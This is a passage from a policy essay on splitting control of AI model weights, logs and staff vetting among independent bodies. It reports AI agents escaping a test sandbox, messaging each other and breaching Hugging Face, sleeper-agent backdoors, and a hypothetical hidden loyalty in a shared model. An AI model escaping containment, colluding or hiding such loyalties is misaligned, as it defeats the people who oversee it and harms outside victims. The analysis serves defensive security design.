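|---|---|
| One | $75,000 |
| Two | $135,000 |
| Three or more | $329,000 |

Colluding employees may steal more than lone ones because together they can defeat controls that would stop one person. But the largest sums may also be the best protected, so that anyone who wants to steal them needs help, which would mean the controls are working as intended.

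The survey also covers only finished investigations in which respondents are reasonably sure who committed the fraud. It misses groups that colluded without being discovered, which could make collusion look rarer and less costly than it is. It also misses many petty thefts by individuals that never reached a professional investigator, which could make the typical lone theft look larger. Nobody knows how large either error is. The survey also can't count the people who considered a fraud and gave up because they would have needed an accomplice, and deterring them is the main benefit that separation of duties is supposed to bring.

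### Guards who rely on each other

People who would never collude can still weaken each other's checks. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security:

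- every extra guard is another possible insider;
- guards may shirk because they assume that someone else will catch what they miss;
- managers who feel safer may take more risks.

The first reason applies even to a company that requires two custodians to approve each copy. Suppose each custodian independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least two are dishonest is about 0.6% with twelve custodians and about 3.6% with thirty. Hiring more custodians to shorten the queue for approvals therefore makes a dishonest pair more likely.

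People may check less carefully when they expect others to catch mistakes. In August 2007, American air force crews at Minot, a base in North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and a crew flew them to Louisiana. People at several stages should have checked whether the missiles carried real warheads, but they skipped or skimmed the checks, and for about 36 hours nobody realised that the weapons were missing. Each person could assume that someone earlier would have stopped the missiles if the warheads were real.

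Three security bodies could all rely on a check that none of them made. A custodian approves an odd request to copy the weights because the vetting authority has cleared the engineer. The log keeper closes the alert because two custodians approved the copy. At the engineer's next review, the vetting authority sees no open alerts and renews his clearance.

Sagan warns about adding guards whose jobs overlap, but he does not prove that fewer guards are always better. The three bodies are less likely to shirk if each answers a different question from its own evidence. The custodian can check whether the destination is suitable, and the log keeper can check whether the amount of data that left matches the approval, so neither can rely on the other's answer. The developer can also plant false requests and see who objects. If the custodians pass a planted request and the log keeper catches it, the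 developer should count this as a failure by the custodians, even though no harm followed.

Managers' overconfidence is harder to test. A board that has paid for three security bodies may feel safe letting more researchers work directly with the weights. The board could ask each quarter how many people have this access, and ask for a reason whenever the number rises.

### One AI model in three offices

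A failure caused by a shared tool is more uniform than any of these. The custodian might use an AI model to assess transfer requests, while the log keeper uses the same model to sort alerts and the vetting authority uses it to summarise staff files. These uses are attractive because all three jobs involve more reading than people can do.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat a model with privileged access as they would an employee with the same access. In adversarial tests, researchers have seen models sabotage tasks, secretly obtain tools they weren't supposed to have, and try to disable the systems that oversee them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean models will behave the same way in ordinary use. They are concerned that many government programmes against insider threats define an insider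 as a person, and so may not cover models.

The same gap could defeat a division of powers. A company may forbid anyone to work for both the custodian and the log keeper, and its staff lists may show that nobody does. But those lists leave out the AI model, which does work for both bodies and for the vetting authority. If the company counted the model as an employee, this arrangement would break the rule against working for both bodies, which is the strictest in the design.

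The worst case would be a hidden loyalty. Whoever trained the model might have taught it to protect any project with a certain code name. The custodian's copy would then rate a transfer for that project as routine, the log keeper's copy would put the resulting alert at the bottom of the list, and the vetting authority's copy would leave the episode out of the engineer's file. No human in the three bodies would have to be dishonest, and the copies wouldn't have to communicate, because identical weights tend to produce the same response to the same cue.

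Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such a trigger is possible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment does not show that any commercial model has one.

An unintentional flaw could have similar effects. If all three bodies rely on a model that tends to treat temporary settings changes as harmless, an engineer who discovers this will know how to get past all three at once.

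A single system can spread very fast. GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's AI platform, has reached over 1.3 million users, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A developer's security bodies would be particularly tempted to use the developer's own model, because the developer can offer it cheaply and without sending secrets outside. These bodies would then be reading their evidence with an assistant trained by the people they are supposed to restrain.

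A disloyal model can hide a theft if it is allowed to close alerts. If it can only add alerts to those that fixed rules produce, the bodies are no worse off than without it, unless staff come to ignore anything it hasn't flagged. The log keeper could let the model rank routine alerts but require a person to see every record of model weights being copied.

Cloud providers create a similar dependence. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for customers' email. They got into accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). These organisations had different staff, passwords and managers, but all trusted the same key. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for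 more detailed logs and had written its own alert.

If the custodian, log keeper and vetting authority all rent from one provider, a dishonest administrator there might reach all three. A shared single sign-on service is a particular concern, because someone who runs it may be able to log in as a custodian to approve a copy of the weights and as a log administrator to delete the record.

### Which remedies remove a shared cause?

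A developer first has to find what the bodies have in common. Besides looking for a common superior, it can list each body's AI models, cloud services, login systems and outside contractors, and then the suppliers behind those, because two security products with different names may use the same underlying model.

Rotation mainly disrupts corrupt deals between people. Klaus Abbink tested it in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), using a bribery game in which some participants kept the same partner while others got a new one each round. Rotation reduced both bribes and the harmful decisions that followed them, which is consistent with corrupt partners needing time to learn to trust each other. A developer can get much of this benefit by choosing the second signer at random. But it should rotate people only within their own body, because a custodian who joins the log keeper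 keeps his old friendships and gains power over the records of his own past actions. Rotation doesn't reduce dependence on a shared AI model, since every new custodian will use the same one.

Giving each body a different appointing authority is the most important remedy against a chief executive because it leaves the bodies without a common superior. It is less effective against capture. Three authorities could each appoint an honest person from the same small group of former AI company employees, and all three appointees might share the industry's blind spots. At least one authority could recruit from banking, nuclear security or public audit. Those recruits would have to learn the technology but would have fewer personal ties to the AI industry.

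*Different suppliers* reduce the risk that shared tools will compromise all three bodies at once. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of selling a compromised model. If the three bodies share one supplier, the chance that all of them have a compromised model is 2%. If they use three independent suppliers, that chance falls to 0.0008%, although the chance that at least one body has a compromised model rises to about 5.9%. This is a good trade-off because the design is meant to survive the failure of one body.

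Real suppliers are less independent than this. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They took 27 versions of the same program, written by programmers working separately, and ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

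Buying models from different companies should therefore protect better against a hidden loyalty, which someone has to plant in each model, than against honest mistakes. A simple rule that a person can read may be a better second check for mistakes than another language model. For example, an alarm that sounds whenever outgoing data exceeds the approved amount will have faults, but probably not the same ones as a language model.

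*Rewards for reporting* are meant to outweigh the bribe in Tirole's bargain. A company can't match what a foreign state might pay for frontier weights, but it may not have to, because splitting the evidence in the example reduced the bribe that the reward had to exceed. The company could also promise leniency to whichever conspirator reports first, which gives each one a reason to fear that another will report before him. American antitrust authorities have offered this to members of price-fixing cartels for decades.

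In a company where honest people greatly outnumber spies, a generous reward for every accusation would bring in many false ones. The company could instead pay only when independent records confirm a report, and protect anyone who was mistaken in good faith. Payment isn't always necessary. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey, tips exposed 43% of the cases, about three times as many as internal audit did, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

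A tip is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If reports go to the vetting authority, a log administrator has nowhere to report suspicions about that authority. A chief executive who controls the reward fund can refuse to pay for reports about himself. An outside trustee could hold the money and receive the reports, but should not read them with the same AI model that the three bodies use.

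## Delay, deadlock and emergency access

Each approver added to make collusion harder also has to read the request, so dividing the three powers takes more staff time per approval and makes the requester wait longer. A needed approval may also never come. Fixing one of these problems may not fix another. For instance, hiring more reviewers shortens a queue but doesn't help if the only person with authority to sign can't be reached.

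### 120 staff hours a day

Suppose an AI company's staff make 400 requests a day involving the model weights, and a reviewer from each of the three bodies spends six minutes on each request. That takes 400 × 3 × 6 = 7,200 minutes, or 120 staff hours, a day. If a reviewer can concentrate on requests for six hours a day, the work requires 20 full-time reviewers. They will probably get bored, and approving every request in ten seconds takes little time but provides very little protection.

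Most requests will resemble the previous day's, so the three bodies can approve classes of routine work in advance. They might agree that for the next 90 days, any engineer with the right clearance may move an encrypted copy of a registered model between two named enclaves, up to twice a month. Software checks each request against those terms and the log keeper still receives a record, but no person reviews it beforehand. If such classes cover 360 of the 400 requests, reviewing the other 40 takes 12 staff hours. Reviewing a random 5% of the routine ones afterwards adds 5.4 hours, for a total of 17.4.

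When the bodies approve a class of routine requests in advance, no person judges each request. A reviewer might wonder why an engineer who leaves next week wants to move a model, but the software checks only that he hasn't used up his two permitted moves. A thief who knows the terms can also shape his request to fit them. Advance approval therefore suits work that stays inside the enclaves, and should never cover exporting weights, reducing what the logs record or changing the approval rules. Anyone who could quietly widen a class would gain many approvals at once, so widening one should require all three bodies to agree, while any one of them should be able to withdraw the class.

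An engineer can wait hours for a review that takes six minutes. Suppose each of the three bodies takes two hours on average to answer, with independent and exponentially distributed response times (a standard assumption about queues). If the bodies review the request in turn, he waits six hours on average. If they all receive it at once, he waits for the slowest, which takes about 3 hours 40 minutes on average. If any two approvals are enough, he waits about 1 hour 40 minutes, less than the average for a single body, because he doesn't have to wait for the slowest one.

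Delay does little harm when people act early, as ICANN's postponed key ceremony showed. An engineer can likewise ask to move a model before the old cluster is full.

There is little public evidence on how much approvals slow AI developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases. These requirements include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The reviews assess whether a model is safe, not whether an employee is honest, so they are only a rough guide to how much delay approving copies of the weights would cause.

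### All three bodies, or any two?

Some actions are too serious for advance approval and need joint consent. Suppose each body answers a legitimate request in time with probability 95%, independently of the others. All three then answer in time with probability

0.95³ ≈ 85.7%,

and at least two do with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 99.3%.

The same arithmetic applies to abuse. The table shows the gains and losses under each rule, assuming each body has a 5% chance of being corruptible.

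| Approvals required | Chance that enough arrive in time | Chance that enough bodies are corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.99% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 99.3% | 0.725% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0125% |

Requiring two approvals instead of three makes a corrupt approval 58 times more likely. But if 40 requests a day need joint consent, nearly six a day would not get an answer in time if all three approvals were required, compared with about two a week if any two were enough. Correlated corruption would make corrupt approvals more likely, and a public holiday or a broken login system could leave more requests without a timely answer.

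A developer can also keep the stricter rule and make each body easier to reach. Suppose each body appoints a deputy who answers 95% of the requests that the main reviewer misses. Each body then answers 99.75% of requests in time, and all three answer about 99.3% in time, almost the same share as under the two-of-three rule. However, the deputies might also be corrupt. If each adds an independent 5% chance of corrupting the body, the chance that all three bodies are corruptible rises to 0.093%, still about an eighth of the two-of-three figure. Deputies cost money, but for exporting weights they seem a better option than a lower threshold.

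### Stopping alone and releasing together

A mistaken stop usually causes some delay, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken export. This difference supports a rule that lets any one body stop an action but requires several to approve releasing or exporting weights.

Letting any one body stop a transfer also makes use of the bodies' different evidence. If each of the three has an independent 60% chance of noticing a problem with a transfer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. The drawback is more false alarms, since three bodies can raise them instead of one.

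The bodies should agree in advance that a stop keeps the weights where they are and prevents new jobs from starting, while logging and monitoring continue. A custodian who could stop the logging service or a security update could use a safety power to prepare a theft. Stopping a public service may also harm customers who depend on it, so the bodies might let one body freeze exports and training but require two to switch the service off, except during an attack.

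OpenAI's published arrangements include something like a power to stop a model's release, but they don't require joint consent to release it. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that includes halting a release. If the committee can use that right in practice, it is a check on the chief executive. But the leadership can go ahead without the advisory group's agreement.

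### Can a power to stop become a power to extort?

A body that can stop a launch can also demand concessions in return for letting it proceed. Suppose the company plans to cut the log keeper's budget, and the log keeper halts the release of a new model the evening before launch, citing "anomalies". If each day of delay costs the company $3 million, restoring the budget may be its cheapest option.

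Making stops expire limits the damage. If a stop lapses after 48 hours unless another body renews it, the log keeper acting alone can threaten a loss of $6 million instead of an unlimited one. That may still give it considerable bargaining power, so it should also have to give specific reasons for each stop. Instead of citing "anomalies", for example, it could report that 2.1 terabytes left an enclave when the approvals covered only 0.3, which another body can check. A reviewer appointed by neither the log keeper nor the chief executive could then examine the evidence within a day and lift the stop if the claim is false. The log keeper should not be able to impose another stop on the same grounds without new evidence.

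A dishonest chief executive might try to wait out the 48 hours, so the end of a stop should never count as approval. The export should then need the same consents as before.

Expiry doesn't help when a body refuses to answer. If all three bodies must agree, any one of them can block a legitimate request by staying silent, without explanation. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two can proceed without the silent body, which is the strongest argument for the lower threshold. A developer that keeps the all-of-three rule should treat a missed deadline as a refusal and send it to the same reviewer who examines stops.

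### Emergency access, step by step

Sometimes the people who can approve an action are unreachable and waiting would do real damage. Imagine that the cooling fails in a data centre at three on a Sunday morning, and staff have two hours to move the only copy of a half-trained model to another enclave. The custodian's duty officers are awake, but nobody at the other two bodies answers. Emergency access gives them a recorded, time-limited way past the normal approvals. It could work like this:

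1. *Trigger.* The duty officers choose from a short list of emergencies that the three bodies agreed on beforehand. The system confirms that they tried the normal approvers, and two officers must sign.
2. *Time limit.* They receive permission for one operation, moving this model to that enclave, and it expires after two hours. The emergency route can't delete logs, change the approval rules or send weights outside the company.
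3. *Notice.* The system alerts the other two bodies as soon as the officers open the route. The officers can't delay or edit the message, and either body can stop the move if someone there wakes up in time.
4. *Review.* Within three days, someone who neither used nor granted the access checks that the cooling really failed, compares the amount of data moved with the size of the model, and makes sure that no spare copy remains.

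Emergency access needs to be designed in advance, because people who improvise it during a crisis tend to leave it in place afterwards. OpenAI recognised this in an early version of its framework, since replaced, which made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies.

The emergency route also limits the security of the whole design. If one duty officer could open it alone, a company that normally requires three approvals would in practice require one, because that officer could falsely claim an emergency. The other bodies would find out, but possibly only after the weights had been stolen. The example therefore requires two signatures and excludes exports.

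Emergency access usually fails because staff come to rely on it. Signs of this are that uses increase while genuine emergencies don't, the same few people keep opening the route for the same task, staff open it minutes after making a normal request, or reviewers approve every use without questions. The developer should look for the cause before blaming the staff. Under the all-of-three rule, nearly six answers a day arrive late, and each gives staff a reason to call something an emergency. A deputy or a new class of advance approval is a better remedy than blame.

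### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to the test, not model weights. The detailed timeline in OpenAI's August technical report makes it possible to examine which decisions could have waited for a second body.

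The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran so that isolated programs could install software without contacting the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected them scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

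Artifactory crashed under the agents' activity late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet early on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

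OpenAI received another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. By 14:43 agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

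They linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work on the model family involved and locked down its weights, although it found and shut down another version on 29 July. The table gives one judgement, in hindsight, on each main decision.

| Decision | Date | Could it have waited for a second body? |
|---|---|---|
| Let the test continue after the network scan | 27 June | Yes, if the test paused meanwhile |
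| Take Artifactory offline | 5 July | No |
| Resume the hacking tests | 7 July | Yes |
| Stop the active tests | 19 July | No |
| Remove accounts that the agents had created | 20 July | Disabling them could not wait, but deleting them could wait until the log keeper had a copy |
| Lock down the weights | By 23 July | No |
| Return the models to use | Later | Yes |

The urgent decisions all stopped something. The others, which let the agents continue or restart, could wait and needed more scrutiny than they got. An asymmetric rule would therefore have suited this incident, provided it treated continuing after a serious alert as a decision that needed consent.

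A second body would not necessarily have decided better. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. A second body given the same incomplete account might well have agreed to resume the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

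OpenAI has since changed its default and now expects on-call staff to pause the activity when its monitors raise a severe alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and plans to specify who may pause work and who may approve restarting it. Stopping when nobody responds is the right default during an attack, just as a request to export weights should be refused if nobody responds.

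日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have saved little time on 19 July, because most of the five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping anything, and the 30-minute rule addresses that longer delay.

Companies still largely decide for themselves whether to restart a model they have withdrawn. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another case, in which OpenAI withdrew an internal model that had publicly posted its test results against instructions. OpenAI later improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use. To its credit, OpenAI withdrew the model without being legally required to, but the public didn't hear about the incident until at least ten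 weeks later. An outside body can't share in the decision to restart a model if it learns of the problem only afterward.

### How the military got the bomb

The history of American nuclear weapons shows what can happen when one of the bodies sharing control keeps arguing that it needs to act faster. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so the armed forces that would use them in a war did not hold them in peacetime. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of nuclear custody, calls this approach assertive control.

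*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), sets out the case military leaders made in 1948 for taking custody of the weapons. They argued that crews needed to handle the weapons they would rely on, and that a task "controlled by two masters" left room for someone to fail to act, through confusion if not neglect. The Atomic Energy Commission's side replied that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. In July 1948, President Truman refused to transfer the weapons, and the two sides instead worked on plans for a rapid handover in an emergency.

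The AEC soon depended on the military to carry out custody. One storage site had 11 AEC staff and about 500 military personnel. By 1950 nobody doubted that the military could inspect and maintain the weapons, because it was already doing so, and the AEC had lost its main technical argument for keeping custody.

For a time, the design of the bombs allowed physical joint control because their nuclear cores were separate. In 1950 Truman could send bombs without cores to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers while the AEC kept the cores in the United States. But flying the cores out in a war would take time. In April 1951 Truman approved sending some complete weapons to Guam, and in June 1953 President Eisenhower let the military have cores to match the bombs it already held at certain overseas sites and on ships.

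The AEC kept formal custody of the most powerful weapons sent overseas, but from June 1956 it could appoint military officers as "custodians". The source is an AEC paper attached to the 1961 *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, from a White House aide to President Kennedy's national security adviser. A military custodian would have failed the common-superior test because his commanding officer could give him orders.

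Also in 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Department of Defense agreed on a form of emergency access. Named commanders could declare a defence emergency, which would transfer the AEC's weapons to the military. The President and the AEC's chairman would receive an immediate report, and the military would return the weapons when the emergency ended. However, the commanders who would receive the weapons could both declare the emergency and decide when it was over.

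Civilian custody disappeared through ordinary transfers, without any use of that rule. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, emphasises that no single decision ended it. When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the AEC held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs. When he left in 1961, the military controlled about 90% of roughly 18,000. Wellerstein attributes the change to the growing Soviet threat, AEC commissioners who fought less hard for custody than their predecessors, and new weapons with sealed cores that were harder to hold separately. He adds that designers could have kept the cores separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

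An AI developer could lose joint custody in the same gradual way by sending copies of a model, one after another, to partners' data centres to serve customers faster, even if each transfer has proper approval. The three bodies should therefore track the share of copies they still jointly control, as well as how often anyone uses emergency access.

Coded locks later restored central control over the use of nuclear weapons, but not the civilian custody that the AEC had lost. In 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code, which higher authorities can withhold until they authorize its use. The military still kept the weapons close to its aircraft and missiles, but a local crew could no longer use them without the code.

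Splitting the decryption key gives an AI developer a similar option for copies stored in many places, though only until someone decrypts them.

A lock also helps only if the people who want speed can't set the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

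## Which bodies could hold each power

Blair's story about the missile codes, which may or may not be true, describes a lock whose code was held by the people it was meant to slow down. A developer that divided weight custody, audit logs and vetting among three bodies would make the same mistake if one person controlled all three. The table compares seven candidate bodies. Its last column is an illustrative suggestion, not a published scheme.

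| Body | Who appoints and dismisses it | Who pays it | What it knows | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company unit | The chief executive | The company | The systems, in detail | Daily custody |
| Board committee | The full board | The company | Governance, seldom security engineering | Logs, through its own staff |
| Trust or foundation | Usually its own trustees | An endowment or the company | Depends on the trustees | A key share, or the right to appoint the log keeper |
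| Paid auditor | The company, often through a committee | The company | How to test controls | A witness's copy of the log's root |
| Non-profit evaluator | Its own board | Donors | AI models | A witness's copy, and the job of reading alerts |
| Government agency | Ministers or the president | Taxpayers | Spies, criminal records and sometimes AI | Background investigations, or a key share |
| Consortium of states | Member governments | Member governments | Little at first | A key share, or a witness's copy |

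### Who appoints them and who pays

Company engineers will have to handle day-to-day custody of the weights, because an outside body couldn't repair a failing cluster at night without its own engineers in the building. An outside custodian without enough staff would depend on the people it was supposed to restrain, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Outsiders can more realistically hold part of custody, such as a key share or a second signature on exports.

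A board committee could employ the log keeper and set its budget, but the committee is only as independent as the board that appoints it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the directors. A log keeper under a committee of Meta's board would therefore still ultimately answer to the chief executive, as the company's other staff do.

Trusts and foundations are supposed to solve this problem. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, can appoint and remove the company's directors. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. If the foundation held a key share, mostly the same people would control both its share and the company's. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of that company's board, and its trustees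 own no shares in the company. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Financial ties to a company can compromise its auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that an AI assessor may rely on one company's contracts, own its shares, or hope to work there later. An auditor with these ties could still be a useful witness to the log, because a witness only signs roots. If it signed a false root to please the company, the other witnesses could expose it.

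A non-profit can oversee AI companies without taking their money. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It also disclosed two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Neither incident was serious, but a state that wanted frontier weights would attack whichever holder had the weakest defences. A non-profit that held only log roots would be a less attractive target because it would have little worth stealing.

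Governments have their own AI evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models, is part of a government department, and its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. Other government agencies hold intelligence files that private vetters lack. But in each country the same government directs the evaluator and these agencies, which makes it harder to keep their powers separate.

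A consortium of states would answer to several governments instead of one. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board includes rival powers. The agency has a limited form of custody over nuclear material, since it owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that a Kazakh company stores. Countries can refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

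### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers can choose their inspectors too. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with the kind of access employees have. By late November both companies had begun doing so, on rather different terms.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they report. Accenture will also assess other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

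On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three: frontier companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, so it could lose more than the evaluation contract if it reported a harsh finding. Anthropic will also pay for Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long term. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators*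 (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but this work depends on that money.

METR has better terms. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. The six staff can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Those exclusions would matter little to someone checking who had copied the weights, since that work requires access records rather than details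 of the architecture.

Anthropic calls this the third of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Some critics also doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors and included protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. METR will study one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, and set its own priorities within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded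 that the terms fell short of employee-level access. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

The rules on conversations are especially relevant to a division of powers. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an executive pressed a custodian to make an unrecorded copy of the weights, the custodian couldn't discuss it privately with Apollo's on-site assessors unless he was on the approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but OpenAI would then know whom they wanted to hear from.

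Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, which is useful because readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

None of the announced terms gives an evaluator custody of the weights, control of the audit logs or authority over vetting. METR can read some of OpenAI's monitoring records, but neither company has said that an outsider can stop it from deleting its records, refuse a request for a copy of the weights, or object to a custodian's dismissal. In many cases OpenAI instead vets the assessors, approving each member of their teams, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

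### The price of being invited back

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company can still depend on the company for access. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes how the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data.

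OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. More worryingly, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their judgement calls. They deserve credit for disclosing this. Even without a bribe or job offer, a log keeper would feel the same pressure if the company could decline to renew its contract.

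The company also keeps its power over employees who talk to evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) makes a similar complaint, that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An outside vetting panel could have read the messages and ruled on them.

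### The January 2026 auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a more demanding arrangement eight months before the companies made their promises. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

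The proposal sets several conditions for independence:

- auditors must disclose their financial relationships;
- standard terms of engagement stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor;
- people wait out a cooling-off period before moving between industry and audit roles, in either direction;
- researchers urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

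The last condition is the least developed. The paper leaves new payment models to be worked out, and until then the audited company would often still pay for the audit.

The paper also grades audits by how much auditors take on trust. At the first of four levels, which the paper considers the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information and a wider look at the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The paper judges that the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

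This limits what an audit can do about a dishonest chief executive, because he would plan to deceive the auditor. At the lower levels he could hand over a clean permission list and a log with one record missing. If a body outside his control had stored the log and witnesses had signed its roots, the auditor wouldn't need to trust him about the log. The auditor can also test whether the log keeper is doing its job, so auditing and the division of powers need each other.

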